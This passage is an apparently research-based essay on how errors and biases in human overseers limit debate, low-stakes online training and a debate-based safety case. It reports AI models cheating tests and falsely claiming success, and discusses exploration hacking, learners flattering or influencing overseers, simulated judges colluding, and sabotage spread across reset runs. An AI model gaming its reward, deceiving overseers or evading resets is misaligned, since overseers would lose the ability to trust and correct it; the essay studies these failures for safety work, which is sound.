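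The designers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording their questions, but they may not know the natural distribution. With either one, they are still assuming that the human is right on all but an ε-fraction of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) likewise assumes reliable human input over the relevant distribution of questions. More training changes the induced distribution, so an error rate measured on it applies only to the questions the debaters were asking at the time.

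Even with a known μ, Bob's classifier is far too large to write down, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question. Irving borrows a trick from cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. After the debate starts with the question in dispute, the protocol saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question. The protocol resets Cliff to the snapshot each time, so he cannot adapt his verdicts as the debate goes on. The protocol then draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many. Finally, Alice and Bob debate, and Bob sets the answers to the questions that Cliff rejects.

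Checking Cliff is easy because it only requires counting his rejections, without knowing the correct answers. In a sample of 3,000 questions, he would reject about 30, give or take five or six, if his rejection rate were 1%, and about 60 if it were 2%.

Cliff must work out in advance which of the human's answers he would reject anywhere in the debate, which may be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree of questions, but does not know how. If each branch had its own share of the allowance, two branches could ask the same question, and the shares would no longer add up properly. Another problem is that debaters with limited computing power could use only ε-fractions that have a short description, and the human's real errors may not have one. Irving's intuition is that something useful would still hold in that case, but he is not confident.

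### Estimating ε without an answer key

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI risk, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many of the questions that matter have no correct answers to compare with the human's.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive an ε-fraction of errors. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose the dispute is about whether some program T stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. Bob can flag every program whose answer has any bearing on T, because these are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob picks the classifier after seeing the question, and asked whether this was right. He was right about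 the version with Cliff, because the snapshot comes after the question.

Irving replied with two ways of setting ε. One relies on the fact that, in some cases, people answer more accurately when they have more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time. Comparing the team's answers with the ordinary judge's on questions drawn from μ gives some information about ε, though Irving concedes that knowing μ is hard. Suppose a team reworks 500 questions and overturns 20 of the judge's answers. If the team is right about those 20, the judge was wrong on at least 4% of the sample. If the team also made ten of the same mistakes as the judge, which the comparison cannot reveal, the true figure is 6%.

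The other way is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on its intended work, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing" but expects designers to need the same approach for many safety parameters. It finds the highest error rate that the debate can tolerate, but does not establish whether the human's actual error rate is lower, so Dai's objection stands on that point. Irving's reply also does not address the comparison with programs.

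In another comment on the same post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that a person's chance of error depends on whether they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness may produce mostly random mistakes, while flattery and other manipulation push mistakes in a particular direction. An ε measured with neutral questions in calm conditions may therefore be too low when the same person judges a debater trained to persuade them.

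### Arguments that tolerate some errors

Two papers from 2026 help with Dai's question about which arguments can survive errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to an ε-fraction of the answers it receives change. Because that fraction is taken over the questions the computation itself asks, Bob could not use up the allowed errors on a dispute that is a tiny part of some larger distribution.

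Chen and colleagues think it natural to require robustness where the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right is of little use. Robustness also reduces the number of checks needed. In their setting, a single model carries out the computation and reports the answers the human would give. With a tolerance of 5%, the model must misreport more than 5% of the answers to change the result, and it then has less than a 1% chance of passing 90 random checks against the human. These checks catch misreported answers but not the human's own mistakes, which count toward the same tolerance. If the human is wrong on 2% of the questions and the model misreports another 4%, the total of 6% may be enough to change the result.

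They suggest making a task robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority answer is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But a majority vote, like averaging, does not remove a misconception that everyone shares.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes robustness a rule of the debate. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among them. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches one the human can judge directly.

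The paper's example is a claim that holds if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says 66 do but the true number is 49 or fewer, she must be lying about at least 17. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and catch a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If she says exactly 50 do, a single lie could change the answer, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rule makes Alice lose in this case, even if she is telling the truth.

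Fractional block sensitivity, the measure of sensitivity, is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and 99 for a claim that requires all 99 papers to hold up. If Alice's original claim is false and she keeps the sensitivity at 4 or less, each run of a three-level debate catches her with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 293 runs catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every piece would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can do fundamentally better.

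This guarantee holds for each individual claim, while the protocol it improves on was sound only on average over a distribution of claims. Both treat the human's answer as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier analyses of debate do the same. Its own guarantees allow for human mistakes, but anyone applying them must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out a check incorrectly.

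Under this definition, Alice wins the last step of the sensitive debate only if her answer matches the human's, so a truthful answer can lose. Suppose the human is wrong on 1% of the claims that reach him, Alice always tells the truth, and one lost run is enough to reject her claim. Over 293 runs, she loses at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^293, or about 95%. She would do better to predict his mistakes and agree with them, as a learner trained on an overseer's scores does.

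### A limit on every comparison

Another approach keeps a uniform bound on the judge's error and trains the learner to minimise the highest loss that any judge within that bound could produce. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) do this in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, for a language model that learns from comparisons of answers it generates during training. They assume that, for every question and pair of answers, the actual judge's probability of preferring the first answer is within w of an ideal judge's.

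The loss measures how badly the learner's policy predicts the judge's choices. For each pair, let h measure how much more training has raised the first answer's probability than the second's. It is the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, minus the same quantity for the second answer. If training has doubled the first probability and halved the second, h is 1.39. Let τ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. The main theorem is then

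robust loss = ordinary loss + w × τ × (average size of h)

Suppose the loss on one pair is A if the judge prefers the first answer and B if he prefers the second. If he prefers the first with probability p, the average loss is pA + (1 − p)B. Changing p by at most w can raise the average loss by at most w times the difference between A and B. In the Bradley-Terry model of choices, A and B differ by exactly τh. For instance, if τh is 2, then A is 0.13 and B is 2.13, so with w = 0.05 the worst judge adds 0.10 to the average loss.

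For a fixed pair of answers, the penalty makes the learner ignore any overseer preference within w of 50% and leave the two answers in the proportions that the reference gave them. The help desk's overseer prefers the padded answer only 51.7% of the time, so with w = 0.05 the learner would no longer drift towards padding. It would not learn that plain answers are better either, because even an unbiased overseer's preference for them is within 0.05 of 50%. If the overseer prefers a flattering answer 70% of the time, the learner treats this as 65% and still learns to flatter. Ignoring the flattery would require w = 0.20, which would also discard every other preference weaker than 70 to 30.

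The theorem centres the set of possible judges on the ideal judge, and the convergence proof assumes that the training signal is right on average for the ordinary loss under that judge. Nobody can consult the ideal judge, but centring the set on the actual overseer seems to fix this. The algebra is the same, and because the ideal judge lies within w of the overseer, the robust loss is still at least as high as the loss under the ideal judge.

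Other restrictions are harder to remove. The proof covers policies whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features, which excludes large neural networks. The ideal judge must never be nearly certain. If he would pick the better of two answers 97% of the time, w has to be below 0.03. The algorithm finds a policy that small changes barely improve, but it may not be the best one because the penalty makes the problem non-convex. The main text contains no experiments.

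The larger difficulty, which β shares, is that the limit w must hold for every pair of answers the policy might ever produce, including those it learns to write late in training. No sample can establish that. Irving's assumption limits the number of questions on which the human can be completely wrong, while the robust objective allows errors everywhere but limits their size. Flattery could easily violate both limits, since it can change a judgment by a large amount and the learner can put it into any answer.

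### Errors that reviewers do not catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the judge's error rate to rise during training even if the judge does not change. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. It argues that the plan could fail without deliberate sabotage, because training on human approval makes the research look correct to reviewers, and the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

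Suppose an agent writes 1,000 research reports. Of these, 90 contain a blunder, which reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 10 contain a subtle error, which they catch one time in ten. The reviewers therefore catch 82 of the 100 flawed reports. If training on their verdicts removes the blunders, they catch only one of the ten flawed reports that remain, and their catch rate drops from 82% to 10%. Anyone still relying on the first figure would greatly overestimate how many of the remaining errors the reviewers catch.

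The reports have improved, though, from 18 undetected errors to nine. Concentration makes matters worse only when the subtle error also earns more approval than honest work. If reviewers approve 70% of the reports that honestly find nothing conclusive, and 90% of those that reach a clear conclusion through a subtle error, training will favour the error and make it more common.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures include only errors that testers caught, so they don't show how many were missed. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to spot, and they support their claim about the concentration of errors with an argument rather than a measurement. The mechanism is the same as in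 best-of-n sampling, where choosing the output a judge rates highest favors outputs the judge has mistakenly overrated.

Agents may make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer to follow. Their errors may also be more correlated than those of different human researchers, because the agents share training data and weights.

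An error rate doesn't measure whether errors occur together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, all ten are wrong in one case out of five. The error rate ε is the same in both situations. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence like this. They add that splitting a question into parts still leaves some that need judgment, such as how well experimental results from one model apply to another.

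In many fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists stopped believing in the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments gave evidence against it. But a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. The designers therefore need to know in advance how often reviewers are wrong, which raises Dai's objection again.

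Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring performance on substitute tasks with known answers. Some tasks are hard for laypeople to judge but easy for experts, so researchers can test an oversight method with lay reviewers and check their verdicts against an expert's. Researchers could also use finished projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, and check whether an agent with its reviewers reaches the conclusion that turned out to be right. Either test would give a real estimate of ε, which Irving's second option cannot. Applying that estimate to research that nobody can yet check requires assuming that reviewers do equally well there and that the agents have not been trained further against those reviewers in the meantime.

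## What the low-stakes alignment argument assumes about the overseer

A system does not have to be right the first time if a wrong answer does little harm and the designers can retrain it soon afterwards. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) used this idea to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of preventing disasters in situations that training did not cover. He argued that if no small number of decisions can do much harm, continued online training handles unfamiliar situations, and only the choice of objective remains. In practice the objective comes from an overseer, so the argument depends on the quality of the overseer's judgments.

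### Christiano's definition

A system receives T inputs in sequence and responds to each. The stakes depend on ρ, the largest difference in utility that any one output can make, and the latency k, the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of a given decision. Suppose a wrong answer from the help desk costs the shop at most £50, and the designers retrain after every 200 answers. Then ρk is £10,000, roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. If the help desk could also approve refunds of up to £100,000, ρk would be £20 million.

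Christiano's goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model of similar ability would achieve, where "aligned" means that the model does what its designers want. The bound holds only up to a constant factor, and it is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. It also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, because otherwise the next round of retraining might never happen.

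Utility has a particular meaning here. Write Uₜ(y) for the expected value of the whole future if the system gives output y in round t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let yₜ be the system's actual output in round t and y\*ₜ the aligned model's. For k = 1, the case that Christiano works through,

Uₜ₊₁(y\*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

because both sides describe the same future, with the system's own outputs up to round t and aligned ones from then on. The system's total shortfall is the utility of an aligned model throughout minus the utility of the system throughout, and the equation lets us write it as a sum over rounds:

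total shortfall = Σ [Uₜ(y\*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Suppose an aligned model would score 100 over three rounds. If the system decides the first round and the aligned model decides the rest, the score is 99. It stays at 99 if the system also decides the second round, and falls to 97 if the system decides all three. The system's three decisions therefore lower the score by 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the total shortfall of 3. So a long-run comparison between two systems becomes an ordinary regret, with one term for each decision.

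Suppose the designers could compute these utilities exactly and train the system by gradient descent on an unbiased estimate of them. If the loss were convex and the aligned model fixed, the standard theorem would give a regret bound of order ρk√T.

Christiano points out that nobody can compute these utilities, since the best decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. He therefore lowers the goal to doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, meaning by the probabilities that someone could reasonably assign at the time. This is a sensible way to deal with ignorance, because if an overseer is 70% sure of many things and right about 70% of them, his surprises roughly cancel. But it doesn't help when the overseer confidently believes something false. The help desk's overseer fully expects customers to benefit from the wrong answer about returns, so the system does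 very well by his expectations.

This is deliberate, because Christiano wrote the post to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which he thinks is probably the main difficulty. He argues that online training is enough if the objective is good. Anyone who uses this argument to show that a particular system is safe must also show that its objective is good.

### Why he expects neural networks to behave

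Christiano expects something like a √T bound for neural networks, although no theorem covers them. He argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, this handicaps aligned and misaligned models alike, so the bound should use the best model that training can find as its comparator. A satisfactory alignment method would also have to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what is needed for the bound. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with such a bound, and he said he would change his mind if later ones were not.

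The aligned model also complicates the argument because it has to change over time to keep pace with the system's growing abilities. Christiano expects similar methods to yield bounds against this moving comparator. He would also accept a bound against the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thinks that would be harder to prove.

These reasons are plausible, but they make the comparator weaker. The best aligned model that training can find might still do worse than the staff it replaces, so zero regret against that model would not show that the shop gained by using it. These reasons also don't help when the overseer is biased, since the policy he scores highest may not be the aligned model.

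### The debate safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and three co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a setting they argue is low-stakes. An AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate before deployment and continues to train it during deployment with debates about its actions.

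Buhl and colleagues say that a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate during deployment below ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

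The claim about training has a large gap, because a model might avoid trying strategies that would earn high reward, and training would then never reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and the sketch leaves open how to rule it out. It adds that ruling it out would be much less useful with a bad reward signal, since a model that explores more thoroughly may then become better at earning the wrong reward. Similarly, Hedge had slightly more true regret with the padded and plain policies when it learned faster.

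The claim about wrong answers depends on the judge, because debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation that relies on the judge's answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

The low-stakes alignment argument assumes that the human judge's systematic error is bounded relative to the true loss. Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so a model simulates the human, and the model's systematic error relative to the human must also be bounded. These errors can add up. If the human's judged loss is within 0.04 of the true loss and the simulation is within 0.03 of the human, the simulation may be off by 0.07. The true regret that remains could then be as high as 0.14 per round, twice the simulation's error, by the derivation of the additive term.

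Trial debates could test the human judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, but good judgment there might not carry over to other fields. In those fields, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the error has to be. For the simulated judge, they worry most that the model might deliberately misrepresent the human, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Tests showing that the simulated judge is incapable of such deception might help, but they may not work for very capable judges. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

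### People and models as judges of the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far current judges are from meeting these demands. People and language models chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for each statement, and the judges chose again.

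| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People improved with debate but not in a comparison condition where a single model argued for one answer. Most of the model judges made no comparable gain. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance (p = 0.068), but debate did not affect every judge in the same way. None of these models had been trained to imitate a person, so the experiment does not test the simulation that the sketch describes. It does show that a developer cannot assume a capable model will respond to arguments as the human it replaces would.

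After the debate, people still chose the false statement about 42% of the time, which is far above 1%. This overstates the problem for the safety case, though, because Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, and did not train the debaters for the task.

### Adapting costs less and less, and bias does not

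The main version of the safety case treats outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest a continuous version, in which regret is of

order ρk√T + ρε′T

The ρk√T term accounts for the damage a system does while it learns to handle new situations. The ρε′T term accounts for the errors that remain after training on this judge, since a fraction ε′ of the T decisions are wrong and each can do up to ρ damage. This term is linear in T, like the 2βT term in the earlier derivation. The rate ε′ is the system's error rate, which can be much higher than the judge's error rate on ordinary questions.

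Take ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignore constants.

| Decisions, T | Adapting, 100√T | Uncorrected errors, 0.01T | Sum per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 0.011 |

The two terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which is 10⁸ here. An assistant that answers ten million questions a day would reach that in ten days. Retraining ten times as often lowers k to 10 and the crossover to a million decisions, because the regret from adapting shrinks while the regret from the errors stays the same.

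The crossover may come even sooner, because ρk√T allows for more regret from delay than necessary. With Hedge, the designers could run k copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy has the score for its last decision before making the next. Each copy faces T/k decisions and has regret of order √(T/k), so the total is of order √(kT). In the example, this matches the regret from the uncorrected errors after only a million decisions.

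Low stakes therefore limit the cost of adapting. A small ρ also makes each of the judge's errors cheap, but retraining on his scores does not make them rarer, and their total cost grows with every decision. To keep it small, the designers must assume that ε′ is small and stays small, which amounts to several assumptions about the overseer:

- He makes few systematic errors on the questions that actually reach him.
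- His errors do not grow as the learner improves.
- The learner cannot influence him, or the process that turns his judgments into training.
- His judgments arrive in time for retraining to use them.
- The errors he misses are no more serious than mistakes in general, or else the designers have allowed for the worst.

### Errors on the questions that arise

Online training makes this assumption milder, because the overseer needs to be reliable only on the questions that come up, and the designers can collect and check a sample of them. But the questions change. If the shop starts selling medicines, the learner can adapt within a week of retraining, while the overseer still knows nothing about drug interactions. Retraining relies on the overseer to handle situations that are unfamiliar to the learner.

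Buhl and colleagues respond by restricting the domain. Their system answers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as which caching rule suits a piece of software, and not questions that call for value judgments. The company monitors researchers' conversations with the system to keep them in scope. Buhl and colleagues hope that moral and emotional biases matter less in this domain, but they expect reasoning failures and other cognitive biases to remain.

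A year later, three of the four authors joined Aleksandr Bowkis in a paper that weakens this reply. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Applying experimental results from one model to another is a fuzzy task. They think AI safety research is full of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Restricting the domain to AI research may exclude some biases, but it still includes these tasks.

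The designers could restrict the domain further, to crisp tasks, and leave the fuzzy judgments to people. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sees some promise in starting with empirical work. He argues that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because having people think about it is a fairly weak check, but that automated empirical researchers could do a great deal to test and improve methods of evaluation. That seems right, but somebody would still have to decide whether the improved methods work on conceptual questions, which is itself a fuzzy judgment.

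A later reviewer of Christiano's post said that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, though the reviewer did not expect a formal proof. This may be true of tasks that people judge well, but it looks premature for other tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress with debate as a training method, but still lists extending debate to fuzzy tasks that have no automatic check and making judges harder to exploit as future work.

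### Errors that grow with the learner

The ρε′T term assumes a constant error rate. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% to 5% over a run, it averages 3%, and uncorrected errors add three times as much regret as they would at a constant 1%.

Some evidence suggests that this can happen. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in Elo, the rating system used in chess, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in safety research, since more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments that are harder to evaluate.

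Online training can make the system more capable during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They partly address this by assuming a system that is not extremely superhuman. The designers could also pause training whenever the system passes a set level of ability and measure the judge's errors again before continuing. In a debate, the opponent also improves and gets better at pointing out flaws. The results from Engels and colleagues suggest that this does not fully make up for a widening gap between the system and the judge, at least when the judge stays the same. A developer relying on a fixed ε′ would have to limit how far the system can outgrow its overseer.

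### A judge the learner cannot influence

Christiano's condition that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt training excludes a system that edits its own scores. Slower influence is harder to exclude. Suppose the help desk's overseer begins with no opinion about opened products and reads the system's answers all day. If most of them tell customers that opened products can be returned, he may come to believe it and mark down the answers that say otherwise. The learner's behaviour would then have caused his bias, so an audit at the start of the run would not have found it.

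Regret does not account for the learner's influence on the overseer. It compares the learner with other policies using the scores this overseer would have given them, although a different policy might have left him with different opinions. If his standards have drifted towards the learner's answers, regret calculated from his scores will be low.

In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed a version of this concern that applies to whole societies. He expects AI to change how people talk to one another and think about what they want. If that change were for the worse, he said, people would be content with where they had ended up, and nobody outside the system could call for another attempt.

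Buhl and colleagues propose practical barriers for the narrower setting they sketch. The copy of the agent that runs code has no outside connection, and the company logs conversations with the other copy and watches for attempts at manipulation. They treat persuasion and blackmail of researchers as a threat that needs its own safety argument, which they leave for later. The barriers seem useful against deliberate manipulation, but they do little about overseers who learn the job from the system's answers, since overseers have to read those answers.

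### Timely judgment

The latency k includes the time the overseer takes to evaluate a decision. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the evidence about whether a decision was good takes two years to arrive. Then k is 7.3 million. Few settings with such a delay are low-stakes, because ρk is the harm that 7.3 million uncorrected decisions could do.

The overseer can avoid the delay by judging how a decision looks at the time. But a quick judgment is more likely to contain a systematic error, so the designers may have to choose between delay and bias. For example, suppose a prompt judge has k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, while a patient judge has k = 10,000 and ε′ = 0.1%. With ρ = 1 and the smaller adaptation term of √(kT), the prompt judge's total after a million decisions is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, and the patient judge's is 100,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. The totals are equal at 100 million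 decisions. After ten billion, the prompt judge's total is about 101 million and the patient judge's is 20 million.

In a long enough run, the more accurate judge does better despite the slow start. But the designers then have to tolerate a ρk a hundred times as large, and the setting may no longer be low-stakes. A sensible compromise is to train on quick judgments and correct them with evidence that arrives later, as with the expert's trusted checks. This works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

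### How serious the missed errors are

An error rate does not measure how much harm the errors do. Suppose 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions get past the overseer, and that 99% of possible mistakes do 0.01 units of harm while the other 1% do 1 unit. If the 10,000 are a fair sample of possible mistakes, the total harm is 199. If the overseer catches every serious mistake, so that all 10,000 are minor, the total is 100. If all 10,000 are serious, the total is 10,000, the full ρε′T.

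Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human errors are less likely the more severe they are, so that the errors that remain are inconsequential. People do pay more attention when a lot is at stake, but only if they can tell that it is. An overseer will notice an answer that insults a customer but not one that misstates the law on refunds, though the second may cost the shop far more. A system trying to do harm would look for serious errors that the overseer doesn't notice.

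The authors don't know where the reward signal fails, so they suppose that every error has the worst possible effect, as if the system were a competent adversary. The sketch therefore does not rely on the optimistic assumption. They then argue that successful sabotage, such as a false research paper that passes repeated checks, would require at least Z bad actions in one run, which is more than an agent with a low error rate will take.

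Because ε is an average, the worst-case allowance has to cover how errors cluster as well as how much harm each one does. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs on 1% of them, and needs 30 bad actions in a run for sabotage. If the errors are independent, it makes about ten per run, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth has the same 1% error rate. With two runs a day, it would succeed at sabotage about every 50 days. The sketch does suggest using a probability distribution over ε instead of a single figure, and such a distribution could include the chance of a thoroughly bad run.

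### Harm in many small steps

Christiano himself raised the best-known objection to the low-stakes setting. If there were so many safeguards that any big change took thousands of small steps, no single decision would matter much, but things could still go badly wrong if people could not understand what each step does. Suppose each of 1,000 mistakes would destroy 0.1% of everything of value, and k is 10. Then ρk is 1%, which looks low-stakes. With an accurate judge, retraining would begin to correct the problem after ten decisions. But if the judge sees nothing wrong with these mistakes and the system makes one every hundred decisions, nothing of value remains after 100,000 decisions.

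In the Filan interview, Christiano described his default picture of failure as one in which "the world will gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever really happens, and cannot work out whom to hold responsible.

*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a page of personal notes, raises a harder case, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. Christiano's definition of utility seems to settle whether the steps towards it are low-stakes, because it assumes that an aligned model makes every later decision. Meeting the first 99 preconditions loses almost no utility, since an aligned model would never complete the set. Because the hundredth step causes the catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the setting is high-stakes. But an overseer who scores each step by its immediate effects would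 find no fault with the first 99, so designers need to look for such sequences before they call a setting low-stakes.

Buhl and colleagues rely on resets to keep small harms from adding up. Each run starts afresh, so the agent cannot prepare something in one run and finish it in the next. They note that this might fail if the system interferes with the reset, or if separate runs coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same underlying model and can each work out what the others will do.

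A biased overseer can have the same effect without any coordination. If the overseer prefers papers that make a system look safe, the papers from every run will be biased in that direction. A reset clears the data centre, but it doesn't undo the agent's training or the conclusions researchers have already drawn from its papers.

### When a single error is irreversible

Online training cannot correct an irreversible mistake. Buhl and colleagues note that where such mistakes are possible, the claims that errors stay rare and that the setting tolerates them both fail. Among other things, they hope to apply similar checks to candidate actions before the system carries out any of them.

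*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what a learner can guarantee in this case. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the learner aims to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. A risk of 0.0001 in each round is an excellent average by the standards of ordinary regret, but it gives the learner a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 100,000.

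The learner never sees its payoffs, but it can ask a mentor to show what he would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that on some problems, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, the possible situations fall into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others, so a learner that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

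The learner can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. An action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, with a loss at most proportional to how different the situations are. The learner runs a version of Hedge that updates only when it asks for help. It asks at random now and then, and whenever the situation is too different from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is about to choose.

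The extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor then goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help. The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk is T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds and one feature, the extra risk is 0.01 and the learner asks 100,000 times. With ten features, the extra risk is about 0.5 and the learner asks about 720,000 times, so the guarantee is weak unless the run is far longer.

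If a mentor shows the learner what to do instead of scoring its actions, the learner has no lenient scores to exploit, but it copies the mentor's mistakes. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, and the theorem does not require the mentor to be safe. A mentor who runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in every round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a million rounds, yet a learner that matches him exactly has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

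## Do trained systems learn their judges' biases?

The derivations so far imply a pattern that experimenters can look for. As a learner keeps training on the same biased judge, its scores from that judge should keep improving, while its quality by the true standard stops improving or gets worse. Suppose the help desk starts by following three policies equally often: the plain one, the padded one, and one that sends gibberish and has a true and judged loss of 0.90. Training soon removes the gibberish, and the average true loss falls from 0.47 to about 0.25. After that, training only shifts answers from plain to padded, so the true loss rises to 0.30 while the judged loss keeps falling, to 0.18.

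*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual course of training a language model against a fixed reward model: its score almost always keeps rising, while people's actual preference for its answers rises for a time and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It doesn't prove that the people are biased, because the reward model only predicts their judgments and may predict them badly. Like the simulated judge in the debate safety case, the reward model adds its own learned-model error to the overseer's bias. If padded answers have a true loss of 0.30, but the overseer would give them 0.18 and the reward model gives them 0.10, more of the overseer's scores can move the reward model to 0.18 but not to 0.30. An experiment is therefore evidence of a bias floor only if it compares the overseer, and not just the reward model, with a standard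 independent of both.

### People checking a model's answers

A research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, *Cognitive Science*, lists reasons people would put systematic errors into a training signal, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They recruited 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the correct answers.

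For each question, participants first estimated how likely each choice was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct most but not all of the time, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave final estimates. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

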